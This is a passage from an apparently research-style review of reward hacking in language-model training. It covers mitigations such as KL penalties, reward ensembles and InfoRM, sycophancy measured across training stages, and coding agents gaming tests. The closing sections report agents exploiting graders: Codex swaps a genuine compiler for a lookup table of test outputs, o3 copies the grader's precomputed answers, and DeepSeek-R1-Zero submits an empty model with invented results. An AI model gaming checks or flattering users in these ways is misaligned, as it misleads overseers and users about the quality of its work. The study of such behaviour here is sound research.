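| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Reward-model ensemble | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| InfoRM | 43.7% | 65.2 | 36.1% | 36.0% |
| Reward auditing | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

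Plain PPO made the model better at solving problems but also fifteen times as likely to game the tests. A developer who looked only at the hidden tests would have seen only the improvement.

The KL penalty reduced hacking in both tasks, but it worked less well on code. It prevented 41% of the rise in sycophancy, but also 26% of the gain in helpfulness. On code, it prevented 25% of the rise in gaming and 42% of the gain in problems solved. The proportions were nearly the same for the other two base models. A penalty that only slowed training could produce both results, if sycophancy tends to develop late in training and gaming early. Beigi and colleagues don't compare the models at equal proxy reward, so their figures can't rule this out.

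The paper's own method, reward auditing, can reduce hacking without making the model less useful. It trains a classifier to recognise likely exploits from the reward model's internal activations, then uses it to lower the reward for suspect responses. Training still includes a KL penalty, but the improvement over the penalty alone comes from changing which responses earn reward.

### Weight averaging and an added supervised loss

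Averaging a language model's weights with those of the reference model partly undoes every change made in training, good or bad. Lin and colleagues found that averaging usually kept more capability than early stopping at a given reward. They compared the two methods only on forgetting, but the same comparison would work for reward hacking. One would take an averaged model and an earlier checkpoint from the same run, with equal proxy rewards, and count the exploits in each. If the averaged model had fewer, averaging would be limiting hacking in a way that early stopping cannot.

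An added supervised loss, whether on human demonstrations or on replayed pre-training text, puts little direct pressure on behaviour that those texts don't cover.

Suppose an exploit appears once in a million responses under the reference model, and training raises it to one in ten while keeping the other responses in proportion. Each demonstration then becomes 10% less likely, so its log-likelihood falls by about 0.11 nats for the whole response. Under a KL penalty, the same change would measure 1.06 nats, about ten times as much.

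The supervised loss is much more useful when the demonstrations include the situation where the reward is wrong. In the earlier worked example, agreement with users' false beliefs rose from 30% to 96%. If the demonstrations contain corrections of such beliefs, each correction loses about 2.8 nats of log-probability. So whether this method restrains a particular exploit depends on what the added data contains. Lin and colleagues tested only whether replay reduces forgetting.

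### Ensembles, averaged reward models and the latent-space penalty

Other methods try to make the reward harder to exploit instead of limiting how far the language model drifts. A reward-model ensemble scores each response with several reward models and uses their average or lowest score, so an exploit has to work on more than one of them. Averaging the weights of several reward models into a single model is a similar method that takes less compute. According to *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), Ramé and colleagues (2024) reduced reward hacking on held-out tests this way.

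Neither approach can remove an error that all the reward models share. If the models learn from the same comparisons, and the annotators favoured responses that agreed with the user, every model in the ensemble may reward sycophancy.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, combine a new reward model with a new restraint. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response into an internal representation, and training encourages that representation to keep what predicts people's preferences and discard the rest. Responses that GPT-4 labelled as reward hacking turned out to lie far from the reference model's responses in this space. The restraint, called IBL, therefore subtracts from the reward

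γ √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)),

where h is the representation of a response, μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the reference model's representations, and γ sets the strength. With a single dimension, the square root would be the number of standard deviations from the mean.

Miao and colleagues had no gold score, so they used GPT-4 to compare the trained models' responses. GPT-4 is a more independent judge here than in Lu and colleagues' experiments, because these reward models learned from Anthropic's preference data rather than GPT-4's rankings. The table gives InfoRM's lead over each rival, which is its win rate minus its loss rate in percentage points, so a smaller lead means a stronger rival. Each figure is an average over four models of 7–8 billion parameters.

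| Rival to InfoRM | Helpfulness prompts | Harmlessness prompts |
|---|---|---|
| One standard reward model | 47 | 60 |
| The same with a KL penalty | 54 | 0 |
| Ensemble, average score | 21 | 33 |
| Averaged reward-model weights | 41 | 44 |

The KL penalty closed the gap on harmlessness prompts, where over-optimised models tend to become far too cautious, but didn't narrow it on helpfulness prompts. The ensemble helped on both. Averaging the reward models' weights helped less, and narrowed the gap on helpfulness prompts for only two of the four models. These comparisons were made indirectly, through a common opponent, so small differences are weak evidence.

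Miao and colleagues also compared the two restraints directly, using InfoRM as the reward model for both. IBL beat the KL penalty by about 40 points on helpfulness prompts and 6 on harmlessness prompts. It beat training with no restraint by 6 points on helpfulness prompts and 21 on harmlessness prompts. On helpfulness prompts, InfoRM alone showed no decline late in training, so the KL penalty seems mainly to have held back real improvement there.

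GPT-4's preference for models trained with the standard reward model dropped sharply late in training, but its preference for models trained with IBL did not. This is good evidence that IBL reduced hacking over the length of those runs, although Miao and colleagues did not match the models on proxy reward either. They also report fewer outliers in InfoRM's internal space, but this is weaker evidence because IBL directly penalises the distance used to identify outliers.

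An outlier penalty also tends to miss reward hacking that makes an already common kind of response more common. In the worked example, the reference model already agreed with 30% of false beliefs, so the penalty probably wouldn't treat an agreeing response as an outlier. Training could triple the rate of agreement while each response stayed close to the centre of the reference distribution.

### Three results that produce the same benchmark chart

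If a developer switches to a capability-preserving optimiser and benchmark scores stop falling, there are three quite different explanations for what has happened to reward hacking, and the gold-score curve shows how much they matter. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, values chosen only for illustration, the gold score peaks at 1.79 when KL is about 20 nats. Suppose benchmark scores under the old optimiser start to fall at that point, so the developer stops there.

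The new optimiser might really reduce hacking. If it lowered β to 0.3, the gold score would be 2.46 at 20 nats and would keep rising until about 106 nats. Ackermann and colleagues' comparison of resets with fixed penalties looks like an example, because the gold scores differ at the same KL.

A restraint on drift might instead only slow the model down. If the model has reached a KL divergence of 5 nats from its starting point by the time the unrestrained run would have ended, its gold score is 1.52 and nothing looks wrong. With more training, the score will reach the same peak and then decline as before. Gao and colleagues' KL penalty is a restraint of this kind, except that their penalised runs settled before drifting as far.

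The worst possibility is that the optimiser preserves benchmark scores but leaves the curve unchanged. Without a drop in those scores at 20 nats, the developer might continue to 100. The proxy reward, which grows roughly in proportion to d, would more than double, while the gold score would fall to 0.79. By 150 nats the model would be no better than it was at the start. This could have happened in Lu and colleagues' high-pressure runs, because their optimiser reduced the benchmark losses that would have stopped a developer using AdamW. They didn't measure whether reward hacking increased.

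### An experiment that could settle it

To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to train two copies of the same model on the same prompts, one with a standard optimiser and one with a capability-preserving optimiser, using the same reward with a flaw known in advance. They could, for instance, fit a reward model to comparisons that slightly favour agreement with users' mistakes, on questions with an answer key, and then freeze it.

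The researchers would save a copy of each model whenever it reached one of several fixed levels of proxy reward, measured on held-out prompts and without any penalty the optimiser adds. Comparing the models at equal numbers of steps would favour whichever optimiser was slower. Comparing them at equal KL would also be unfair, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n selection for similar gains.

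Two levels of selection strength would be too few to show how the true objective responds. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) describe four ways it can respond as selection on a proxy gets stronger: it can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or keep falling. They claim that these are the only possible patterns for any bounded true objective. This claim is too strong, because if the true objective rises and falls several times as the proxy score increases, its average among the selected responses can also rise and fall several times as selection gets stronger.

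At each level, the researchers would measure three things:

- capability, on neutral benchmarks;
- hacking, on prompts where the reward is known to be wrong and on some where nobody planted a flaw;
- the true objective, from the answer key or from careful human judges who had no part in training.

The unplanted cases matter because exploits can spread to other behavior. In Beigi and colleagues' experiments, a model trained to exploit a coding reward also became 22.5% more sycophantic, although its training didn't reward sycophancy.

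Researchers can also check the last two measures against each other. If the proxy reward is the true value plus an error, then of two models with the same proxy reward, the one with less error must have the higher true value. So if one model appears to hack less but its true value is no higher, it is probably using an exploit that the researchers haven't counted.

They would also need to label responses from the optimised models, not just the reference model. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) shows that samples from the reference model can miss rare errors that training later exploits. Suppose 0.1% of the reference model's responses are bad, spread evenly over 100 kinds, and the judge overrates them all. If each label corrects the judge on only one kind, the paper's theorem implies that even after 70,000 labels on ordinary samples, strong optimisation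 could probably still make more than 10% of responses bad. About 1,500 labels would be enough with the paper's method, which samples from a model already optimised against the judge and gives extra weight to that model's less likely responses. The method assumes that the judge is close to the truth in a sense that Dandapanthula and colleagues admit is usually impossible to verify.

Detecting a difference between hacking rates of 30% and 35% would take about 1,400 prompts for each model. Repeating the training matters at least as much as the number of prompts, because runs of the same experiment can end very differently, as they did for Li and colleagues. Two more runs with a correct reward would show how much useful learning each optimiser prevents.

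If the capability-preserving optimiser produced less hacking at every level of proxy reward, that would strongly support using it to push the reward further. Equal hacking at every level would mean it only changes how fast training raises the reward. The researchers should also compare the optimisers at the last checkpoint before each one's benchmark scores drop, since a developer following the rule would stop there. An optimiser could produce less hacking at each reward level and still produce more by that checkpoint, because its scores take longer to drop and training continues further.

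Ackermann and colleagues come closest to this design. They trained against the same proxy with several restraints, tuned the strength of each, and checked the results against a gold model or the right answers. But they didn't compare the models at equal proxy reward, and their main comparisons don't separately test abilities that training might have damaged. Beigi and colleagues separate hacking from useful performance, but they give one result for each method rather than results at increasing levels of reward. Saving more checkpoints and scoring them with the frozen reward model would supply much of the missing comparison in both studies.

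## Sycophancy measured across training stages and levels of pressure

Several groups have measured sycophancy at successive points in training, and they disagree about how much of it comes from preference training. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that some forms of sycophancy rose during reinforcement learning while others showed no clear trend. Many later papers still named preference training as the main cause, but Yang and colleagues point out that these papers usually did not test the model at earlier stages. Recent studies have tested this more directly by varying the strength of selection, the amount of preference data or the stage of training.

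### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured how often public reward models score a response that agrees with the user above one that corrects them. They used factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' test set. In some prompts the user suggests an answer ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure"), and in others the user challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses when told to support the user and 64 when told to put accuracy first. For example, when a user suggested that muscle turns into fat without exercise, one response called this basically right and another explained that it can't happen.

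Three reward models, ranging from 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, then scored the responses. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

The reward therefore favoured correction on most prompts, which is better than we would expect if it simply favoured flattery. The 30–40% figure is uncertain. Because the two sets of responses were written under different instructions, they may differ in warmth or confidence as well as in content, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length. Their list of prompt templates also includes one in which the user suggests the right answer. If they counted those prompts, some of the agreement the reward models favoured was correct.

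Shapira and colleagues next tested whether these reward gaps predict the effect of best-of-N selection. They divided the prompts by which kind of response had the higher average reward, then applied the selection to ordinary responses from a different model, a Llama 3 model trained only with supervised fine-tuning. As N grew, the chosen response agreed with the user more often on prompts where agreement had the higher average reward, and less often on the others.

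This test isolates the effect of pressure because only N changed within each group of prompts. Shapira and colleagues did not run a general benchmark on the selected responses, though selection leaves the model's weights unchanged.

An overall sycophancy rate could hide this split. Suppose the reward favours agreement on 35% of prompts, and selection raises agreement on those from 30% to 50% while lowering it from 30% to 15% on the rest. The overall rate falls from 30% to 27%, so the model appears to improve even though it has become much more sycophantic on the first group.

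Shapira and colleagues also compared the Llama model with a version trained further with PPO, which was more sycophantic across the full set of prompts. They report no capability scores for this pair either.

The human comparisons behind such rewards show a similar mixture. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model grade how strongly each response agreed with the user in three public datasets. The preferred response was more often the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's preference data, 8.6 in votes from Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries.

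Much of this preference was for agreement with users who were right. On false moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was 23.4 points in the Chatbot Arena data, 3.4 in Anthropic's and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Annotators evidently don't all favor flattery, and a reward model could learn quite different preferences from different datasets.

### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues also propose a way to stop reward training from increasing sycophancy. They require that, on prompts where the user states a false belief, the trained model agree no more often than the reference model did. Many models meet this condition, so they choose the one with the smallest KL divergence from the model that ordinary reward training aims for. They prove that this is equivalent to subtracting a fixed amount λ from the reward of every agreeing response to the prompt, with

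λ = max{0, (1/η) × log(m₁/m₀)}.

As before, m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(η r) over the reference model's agreeing and correcting responses. The penalty multiplies the weight of each agreeing response by exp(−ηλ), so

odds after training = odds before × exp(−ηλ) × m₁/m₀.

When m₁ exceeds m₀, this value of λ makes the last two factors cancel, which leaves the odds unchanged. When the reward already favours correction at that pressure, λ is zero and training proceeds as usual.

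In the earlier example where agreement earned one extra unit of reward, the penalty λ is 1 at any pressure η, but λ generally changes with η. In the example where every correction earned 1 and 1% of agreeing responses earned 5, the formula gives no penalty at η = 1 and a penalty of 1.7 at η = 2. A developer who set the penalty at the lower pressure and then pushed the reward harder would have no protection.

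Computing a separate λ for each prompt would take a lot of computation, and the values might not suit new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore derive a version with one λ for all false-belief prompts. It keeps average agreement from rising, but agreement can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others.

The larger practical difficulty is detecting when a response agrees with a user's mistake, which requires recognising both the mistake and the agreement. Shapira and colleagues suggest using a language model as a judge, a small classifier or a probe of the model's internal activations. But users often imply their beliefs without stating them, and a response can endorse a belief through what it leaves out. Any detector will make errors, and the training algorithm may exploit them.

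Even a fairly good detector can fail at high pressure. Suppose it misses one agreeing response in ten in the one-unit example. With λ = 1, agreement rises from 30% to only 33% at η = 1, but it reaches 73% at η = 4 because the missed responses keep their full reward and training makes them far more common.

Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward. No one has yet tested whether the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of preference training than a cruder one. The minimal penalty is designed only to prevent an increase in sycophancy, so a model that was sycophantic before reward training would stay that way.

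### Sycophancy from neutral preference data

Preference training can increase sycophancy even when the data does not favour agreement. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied two open models, OLMo 3 (seven billion parameters) and Tülu 3 (eight billion). Both went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses an automatic check of the answer, such as unit tests, instead of a learned reward.

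Blank and colleagues asked each model 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, then challenged its answer with one of eleven messages, ranging from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." They counted how often the model abandoned its correct answer. Every model could answer all 1,000 questions correctly when unchallenged, so differences in knowledge can't explain differences in how often they abandoned correct answers.

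They also measured accuracy on the full MMLU test at the same checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | OLMo 3: gives in | OLMo 3: MMLU | Tülu 3: gives in | Tülu 3: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12.5% | 56.3% | 11.4% | 57.6% |
| DPO | 31.6% | 57.5% | 7.0% | 57.5% |
| Verifiable rewards | 33.0% | 58.0% | 5.3% | 57.8% |

OLMo 3 became more than twice as likely to give in, while its MMLU score rose. Some of the MMLU gain probably reflects better formatting, since fewer replies lacked a readable answer. Tülu 3 became less likely to give in, and its MMLU score barely changed. A developer who saw only the MMLU scores could not have known that sycophancy had risen in OLMo 3 and fallen in Tülu 3.

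The difference seems to come from how the developers built the preference data. For about half of OLMo 3's pairs, they took the preferred response from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the rejected response from the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, without judging each pair. This is called delta learning because the student learns from the difference between a strong and a weak model. For most of the remaining pairs, GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of 23 models.

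In DPO, the implicit reward that best explains strong–weak pairs is

log( p_strong(y) / p_weak(y) ).

Training on strong–weak pairs rewards whatever the strong model does more often than the weak one, including unintended habits. Under the eleven challenges, the larger Qwen model gave in 13.6% of the time and the smaller one 0.6%. OLMo 3 gave in 38.1% of the time when trained on the strong–weak pairs alone, and 21.1% when trained on the judged pairs alone.

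Blank and colleagues then trained fifteen more versions of OLMo 3 with different pairs of teachers. The log ratio of the two teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. When they swapped the original labels, so that the small Qwen model's responses became the preferred ones, OLMo 3 gave in only 0.6% of the time. But its MMLU score also fell to 39.3%, partly because the test cut off its longer answers, so choosing between the two versions by benchmark score would have favored the more sycophantic one.

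Almost nothing in OLMo 3's preference data seems to teach the model to give in to the user. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and the user corrected a fact in just eleven, none of which involved sycophancy. According to a language model judge, 5.9% of preferred responses and 6.4% of rejected ones agreed with the user. When exactly one of the two responses endorsed a false belief, that response was preferred only 10.6% of the time.

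These comparisons would teach a reward model to favour correcting false beliefs, so the bias that Shapira and colleagues trace to mixed pairs doesn't explain the increase. Their covariance identity can still apply, because it concerns the resulting reward on a given prompt, however that reward arose. The model apparently generalised from ordinary comparisons between strong and weak responses to conversations in which a user objects.

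This also makes sycophancy hard to remove by filtering out examples. Blank and colleagues used an attribution method to filter out up to 60,000 examples, with only weak effects on sycophancy. The method's developers had removed 63% of a different unwanted behaviour by filtering out 30,000.

They also trained OLMo 3 on random samples of the strong–weak pairs, which gives a dose-response curve:

| Strong–weak pairs | Gives in | MMLU |
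|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 56.3% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% | 56.6% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% | 56.8% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% | 57.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% | 57.3% |
| 125,000 | 38.1% | 57.7% |

About 75,000 pairs were enough to match the official DPO checkpoint, which was trained on roughly 260,000 examples. As the samples grew, the trained model also gave the preferred response the higher probability in more of the pairs, and this measure followed a similar curve.

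This is unusually direct evidence against the rule that a developer can push a reward harder as long as benchmark scores hold. The experiment measured how well the model had learned the preferences, how well it did on MMLU, and how often it gave in, and all three rose together. A developer who kept adding data because MMLU had not fallen would have tripled how often the model gave in.

However, MMLU is only one benchmark, and other abilities might have declined. The experiment also varied the amount of data rather than η. More data meant both more training steps and more varied examples, so the curve does not show how sycophancy would change with a weaker KL restraint on a fixed dataset.

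Other training methods besides DPO also make models give in more often. Blank and colleagues tried six other methods that learn from preferred and rejected responses, and the resulting models gave in 32.4% to 44.5% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone raised the rate to 21.3%, an increase a little under half as large as the one from official DPO. Models can evidently learn some of this tendency by imitating preferred responses, without comparing them with rejected ones.

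### Three model families, stage by stage

Yang and colleagues base their conclusion, that sycophancy mostly arises before preference training, on OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, an open model with three billion parameters. They tested each one from the end of pre-training to the final release. They used three published benchmarks, each with its own idea of sycophancy:

- SycEval asks questions about mathematics and medicine, then challenges the answers with increasingly forceful rebuttals. The score reflects how often the model abandons a correct answer.
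- The Perez tests introduce a user with stated beliefs, who asks which of two positions the model supports. The score is how often the model sides with the user, so 50% is neutral.
- ELEPHANT covers personal advice. It counts responses that validate the user's feelings, avoid direct guidance or accept the user's framing of a problem.

| Benchmark | Model | Pre-training | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Final |
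|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Perez | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
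| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. It lowered the score in four others and left one unchanged, and the average change over all nine was about 0.3 points. Every supervised fine-tuned model already scored at least 92% as high as it did after preference training.

This is strong evidence against treating preference training as the default explanation for sycophancy. It covers three model families, two preference algorithms and a much wider range of behaviour than the MMLU challenges. On personal advice, most of the increase had clearly happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning. The SycEval results are less clear. Scores were high after pre-training and then fell, but models at that stage often write malformed responses that are hard to judge.

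The largest increase after supervised fine-tuning came during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which was not one of the stages in dispute. OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% during this stage. A developer might expect the stage to be safer because verifiable rewards are meant to avoid the biases of human preferences. Tülu 3's score rose by only 1.5 points in the same kind of stage, so verifiable rewards don't always lead to such a large increase. The benchmark results don't identify the cause of OLMo 3's increase.

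Yang and colleagues give no general-capability scores in the main paper. Blank and colleagues provide some of this missing information with MMLU results for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, since both groups used the developers' released checkpoints. OLMo 3's MMLU score rose by half a point during the stage in which its opinion agreement rose by 11.7 points. Its rate of giving in to factual challenges rose by only 1.4 points, so a developer who tested only that form of sycophancy would also have missed most of the change.

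Yang and colleagues examined the training data to find out where the sycophancy came from. They compared each model's internal activations on sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers, and took the average difference as a direction associated with sycophancy. They then measured how strongly samples from each dataset activated that direction. Supervised fine-tuning data and preference data scored about the same on average in SmolLM3, while preference data scored higher in OLMo 3 and lower in Tülu 3.

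But supervised fine-tuning used 7 to 43 times as many examples. In every family, the four highest-scoring datasets also came from that stage. Yang and colleagues infer that most exposure to sycophantic text happens during supervised fine-tuning.

However, a model's exposure to sycophantic responses is a weak guide to how much its behaviour will change. DPO trains a model on the difference between preferred and rejected responses, so the effect depends on whether the preferred ones are more sycophantic. Yang and colleagues found that, by this measure, they were more sycophantic in all three families. A small dataset that consistently favours a trait may change a model more than a large one in which the trait is incidental.

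The direction is also uncertain for OLMo 3. Adding it to the activations raised the model's average sycophancy score by less than one point out of 100, compared with more than 20 points for each of the other two models. Yang and colleagues describe the data analysis as suggestive rather than causal.

They also acknowledge that stronger models wrote much of the supervised fine-tuning data, and that those models had already gone through preference training. If that training made the stronger models sycophantic, the models fine-tuned on their data could pick it up by imitation. In Yang and colleagues' stage-by-stage measurements, the sycophancy would then appear to come from supervised fine-tuning. The experiments on teacher models make this plausible, though nobody has traced it for these three model families.

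### Why the results are compatible

On the models that both groups tested, the results on factual challenges agree in direction. Blank and colleagues found that DPO increased how often OLMo 3 gave in by 19.1 points, and SycEval also shows an increase of 3.3 points. For Tülu 3, both tests show decreases, of 4.4 and 5.8 points. The groups differ over how large the increase in OLMo 3 was and how typical that model is.

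The wording of the challenge can change how much sycophancy a test measures. Blank and colleagues also tried six messages in which the user named a wrong option. With these, OLMo 3 gave in 97.5% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 96.7% after DPO and 94.5% at the end of training. From these messages alone, one would conclude that sycophancy was fully established before preference training began. Blank and colleagues say the choice of wording doesn't affect their findings, because these rest on differences between models. But the difference between OLMo 3's training stages mostly disappears when the user names an option.

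SycEval's rebuttals include arguments and citations, so they may likewise leave less room for an increase. The set of questions in SycEval can also differ between checkpoints, because a model can abandon only the answers it first gets right, and each checkpoint may get different questions right. Blank and colleagues avoided this by using the same 1,000 questions throughout.

High starting scores also make later changes look small, because in the idealised formula, reward training multiplies the odds of a behaviour. Tülu 3's opinion agreement rose from 84.8% to 92.0% during DPO, which roughly doubled the odds, from 5.6:1 to 11.5:1. The same increase in odds would raise another model's agreement from 30% to 47%. The formula is only approximate when applied to an average over many prompts, but it shows how DPO could push a model substantially towards agreement even if the model started DPO with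 92% of its final score.

Comparing training stages shows how sycophantic a model was before and after one particular recipe, at the strength its developers chose. It doesn't isolate the effect of pressure on the reward, because the data, prompts and training method also change between stages. Yang and colleagues show that much of the sycophancy in these recipes appeared before preference training, but a developer who wants to raise η needs to know how much sycophancy the extra pressure would add.

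Of the experiments here, only the best-of-N experiment by Shapira and colleagues varied the strength of selection while keeping the reward and the model fixed. The effect depended on the prompt, with more selection reducing sycophancy wherever the reward favoured correction. This supports pushing that reward harder on those prompts, at least over the range of N they tested.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues varied the reward while keeping the rest of training the same. They trained a small Llama model with GRPO against a language-model judge, whose instructions either emphasised or suppressed a value such as empathy or social harmony. After 1,000 steps, the rate of inappropriate agreement was 2.95 points higher in the models trained with the emphasised values. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values increased sycophancy in some cases and reduced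 it in others. They don't report a general-capability score with this result.

For Tülu 3, changing the reward had a much larger effect. Blank and colleagues kept the official prompts but had the large and small Qwen models write new preferred and rejected responses, then ran DPO from the same supervised fine-tuned checkpoint. The new model gave in to challenges 27.0% of the time, compared with 7.0% for the official DPO model. It scored 58.5% on MMLU, a point higher than the official model.

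## Reward hacking by coding and tool-using agents

A language model working as an agent writes and runs code, edits files and tries again over many steps. Developers often compute its reward with a program, such as a test suite or a checker that inspects the finished files. Annotators' tastes don't affect this score, so the preference for agreement that Shapira and colleagues trace to comparison data no longer matters. But tests cover only some cases, and an agent can pass them without doing the job.

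Most of the theory carries over because the formula for the trained model works with any reward. Suppose the reward is 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing. On an easy task, the agent solves the problem honestly in 40% of attempts, exploits the tests in 1% and fails in the rest. At η = 5, its pass rate rises from 41% to 99%, and exploits make up 2.4% of attempts. On a hard task, honest solutions and exploits each start at 1% of attempts. The pass rate rises from 2% to 75%, but half of the passes are still exploits because training cannot favour honest solutions over exploits that earn the same reward.

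This treats each task separately. In a real network, an exploit that works on many tasks could spread the way shared wrong answers did in Li and colleagues' multiplication experiment, while honest solutions differ from task to task. Heavy-tailed errors are less of a concern when the reward is a pass rate, which can't exceed 1, but a reward for speed has no such upper limit.

Unlike sycophancy, a coding agent's exploit can raise the capability score along with the reward, because developers usually measure coding ability with tests too.

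### Visible and hidden tests in SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on 30 programming tasks, ranging from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. For each task, the agent receives a written specification and visible validation tests that each check a single feature. A hidden second set of tests checks the same features in combination. For a SQL database, the visible tests cover joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a hidden test may need all three in one query. The specification already requires these combinations, and a reference program passes both sets.

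If s_val is the share of validation tests that a program passes and s_test the share of hidden tests, the reward hacking gap is

Δ = s_val − s_test.

Validation scores were close to the maximum for every model, so they were of little use for telling good programs from bad ones. Scores on the hidden tests varied widely. The gap between the two scores tended to be larger on bigger tasks. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

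SpecBench offers some support for relying on capability, since models with higher MMLU scores had smaller gaps. But no model's gap reached zero, and even a strong model could have a large one. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points when running Claude Opus 4.6.

The trend comes partly from how the gap is calculated. When scores on the visible tests are near 100%, the gap is almost the same as the failure rate on the hidden tests, and we would expect better models to fail fewer of those harder tests. Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as a sign of gaming, but when they inspected the programs, they found few deliberate exploits. More often, an agent had written separate code for each feature and the pieces didn't work together. One such database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. It was unfinished, but a user could run simple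 queries on it, so counting the whole 65-point gap as reward hacking seems too harsh.

A case study in SpecBench shows the same difficulty. It tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had built under human supervision, without using SpecBench's tests. The compiler still had a gap of 14.5 points, mostly because it failed to reject invalid programs. The agent can't have gamed SpecBench's tests, since it never worked from them, so the gap reflects something that the other test suite guiding its development didn't cover. That suite also supplied 150 of the 299 hidden tests, so the compiler's hidden score is probably too high.

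### More pressure on a single model

A developer can't infer from a correlation across models how further reward training would affect any one of them. Suppose a weaker model has a gap of 30 points and a stronger one has a gap of 15. If further reward training widens both gaps by 5 points, the stronger model still has the smaller gap, even though the training made both models worse. The models in SpecBench also differ in size, training data and training methods, and most of the open-weight ones ran in different agent software from the leading commercial models. Any of these differences could contribute to the trend.

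Zhao and colleagues come closer to the developer's question by giving a fixed model more steps to search for a high-scoring program. This increases selection pressure much as a larger N does in best-of-N selection.

In one of these searches, on the C compiler task, OpenAI's Codex agent first wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later replaced the compiler with a 2,900-line lookup table of outputs, which it had obtained by running the visible test programs through an existing compiler. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search selected it for its higher visible score. If the visible pass rate had been a training reward at η = 10, the formula would have multiplied the odds of the table relative to the genuine compiler by about 81.

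Across all tasks, longer search did not reliably close the gap. For Codex and Claude Code, the typical gap grew in later steps, and the worst cases often got worse. With a strategy that keeps refining the best candidate so far, the typical gap stayed flatter but didn't disappear.

The gap between visible and hidden test scores can grow even as a program improves. If an agent's program goes from passing 20% of the visible tests and 15% of the hidden ones to passing 100% and 60%, the gap rises from 5 points to 40, but the program is far more useful. The compiler search, by contrast, made its program worse, since the hidden score fell from 43% to zero.

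An earlier study by the same researchers, included as an appendix, has a similar limitation. They asked agents to speed up 43 pieces of code for graphics processors. The proxy was the speed of each piece on its own, and the real measure was how fast a whole model trained with the new code in place. The gap between the success rates on the proxy and the real measure grew from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. The researchers counted a result as hacking if the piece ran faster but training did not. A genuine improvement could also meet that definition, because speeding up a step that takes 1% of the training time can shorten training by at most 1%, which measurement noise could easily hide.

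Asking the model to review its own work for hacking had mixed results in that study. When every new record triggered a review, the hacking rate fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on the graphics tasks but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of algorithm problems.

Better visible tests did not reliably help either. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to SpecBench, the gap on the SQL database fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the C compiler grew by 25 points. The SQL database has only 11 hidden tests, so in a single run its improvement would be about three tests. The extra tests seem to help when an agent is able to build what they require but otherwise has no reason to.

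### Sibling models with different training

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured success and exploits separately, which avoids much of the ambiguity in SpecBench's gap. Thirteen models carried out jobs such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. A grader outside the agent's workspace checked for success by recomputing the right results, and a set of rules searched the record of commands and file accesses for exploits. A run could therefore count as both successful and exploitative.

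In one run, OpenAI's o3 had to extract certain identifiers from a 50-megabyte log. It found a file containing the grader's precomputed answers and copied them in two steps, whereas extracting them from the log takes about eight. In another run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was supposed to train and evaluate a model. It read the submission checker, saw that the checker never loaded the model, and submitted an empty model file with invented results.

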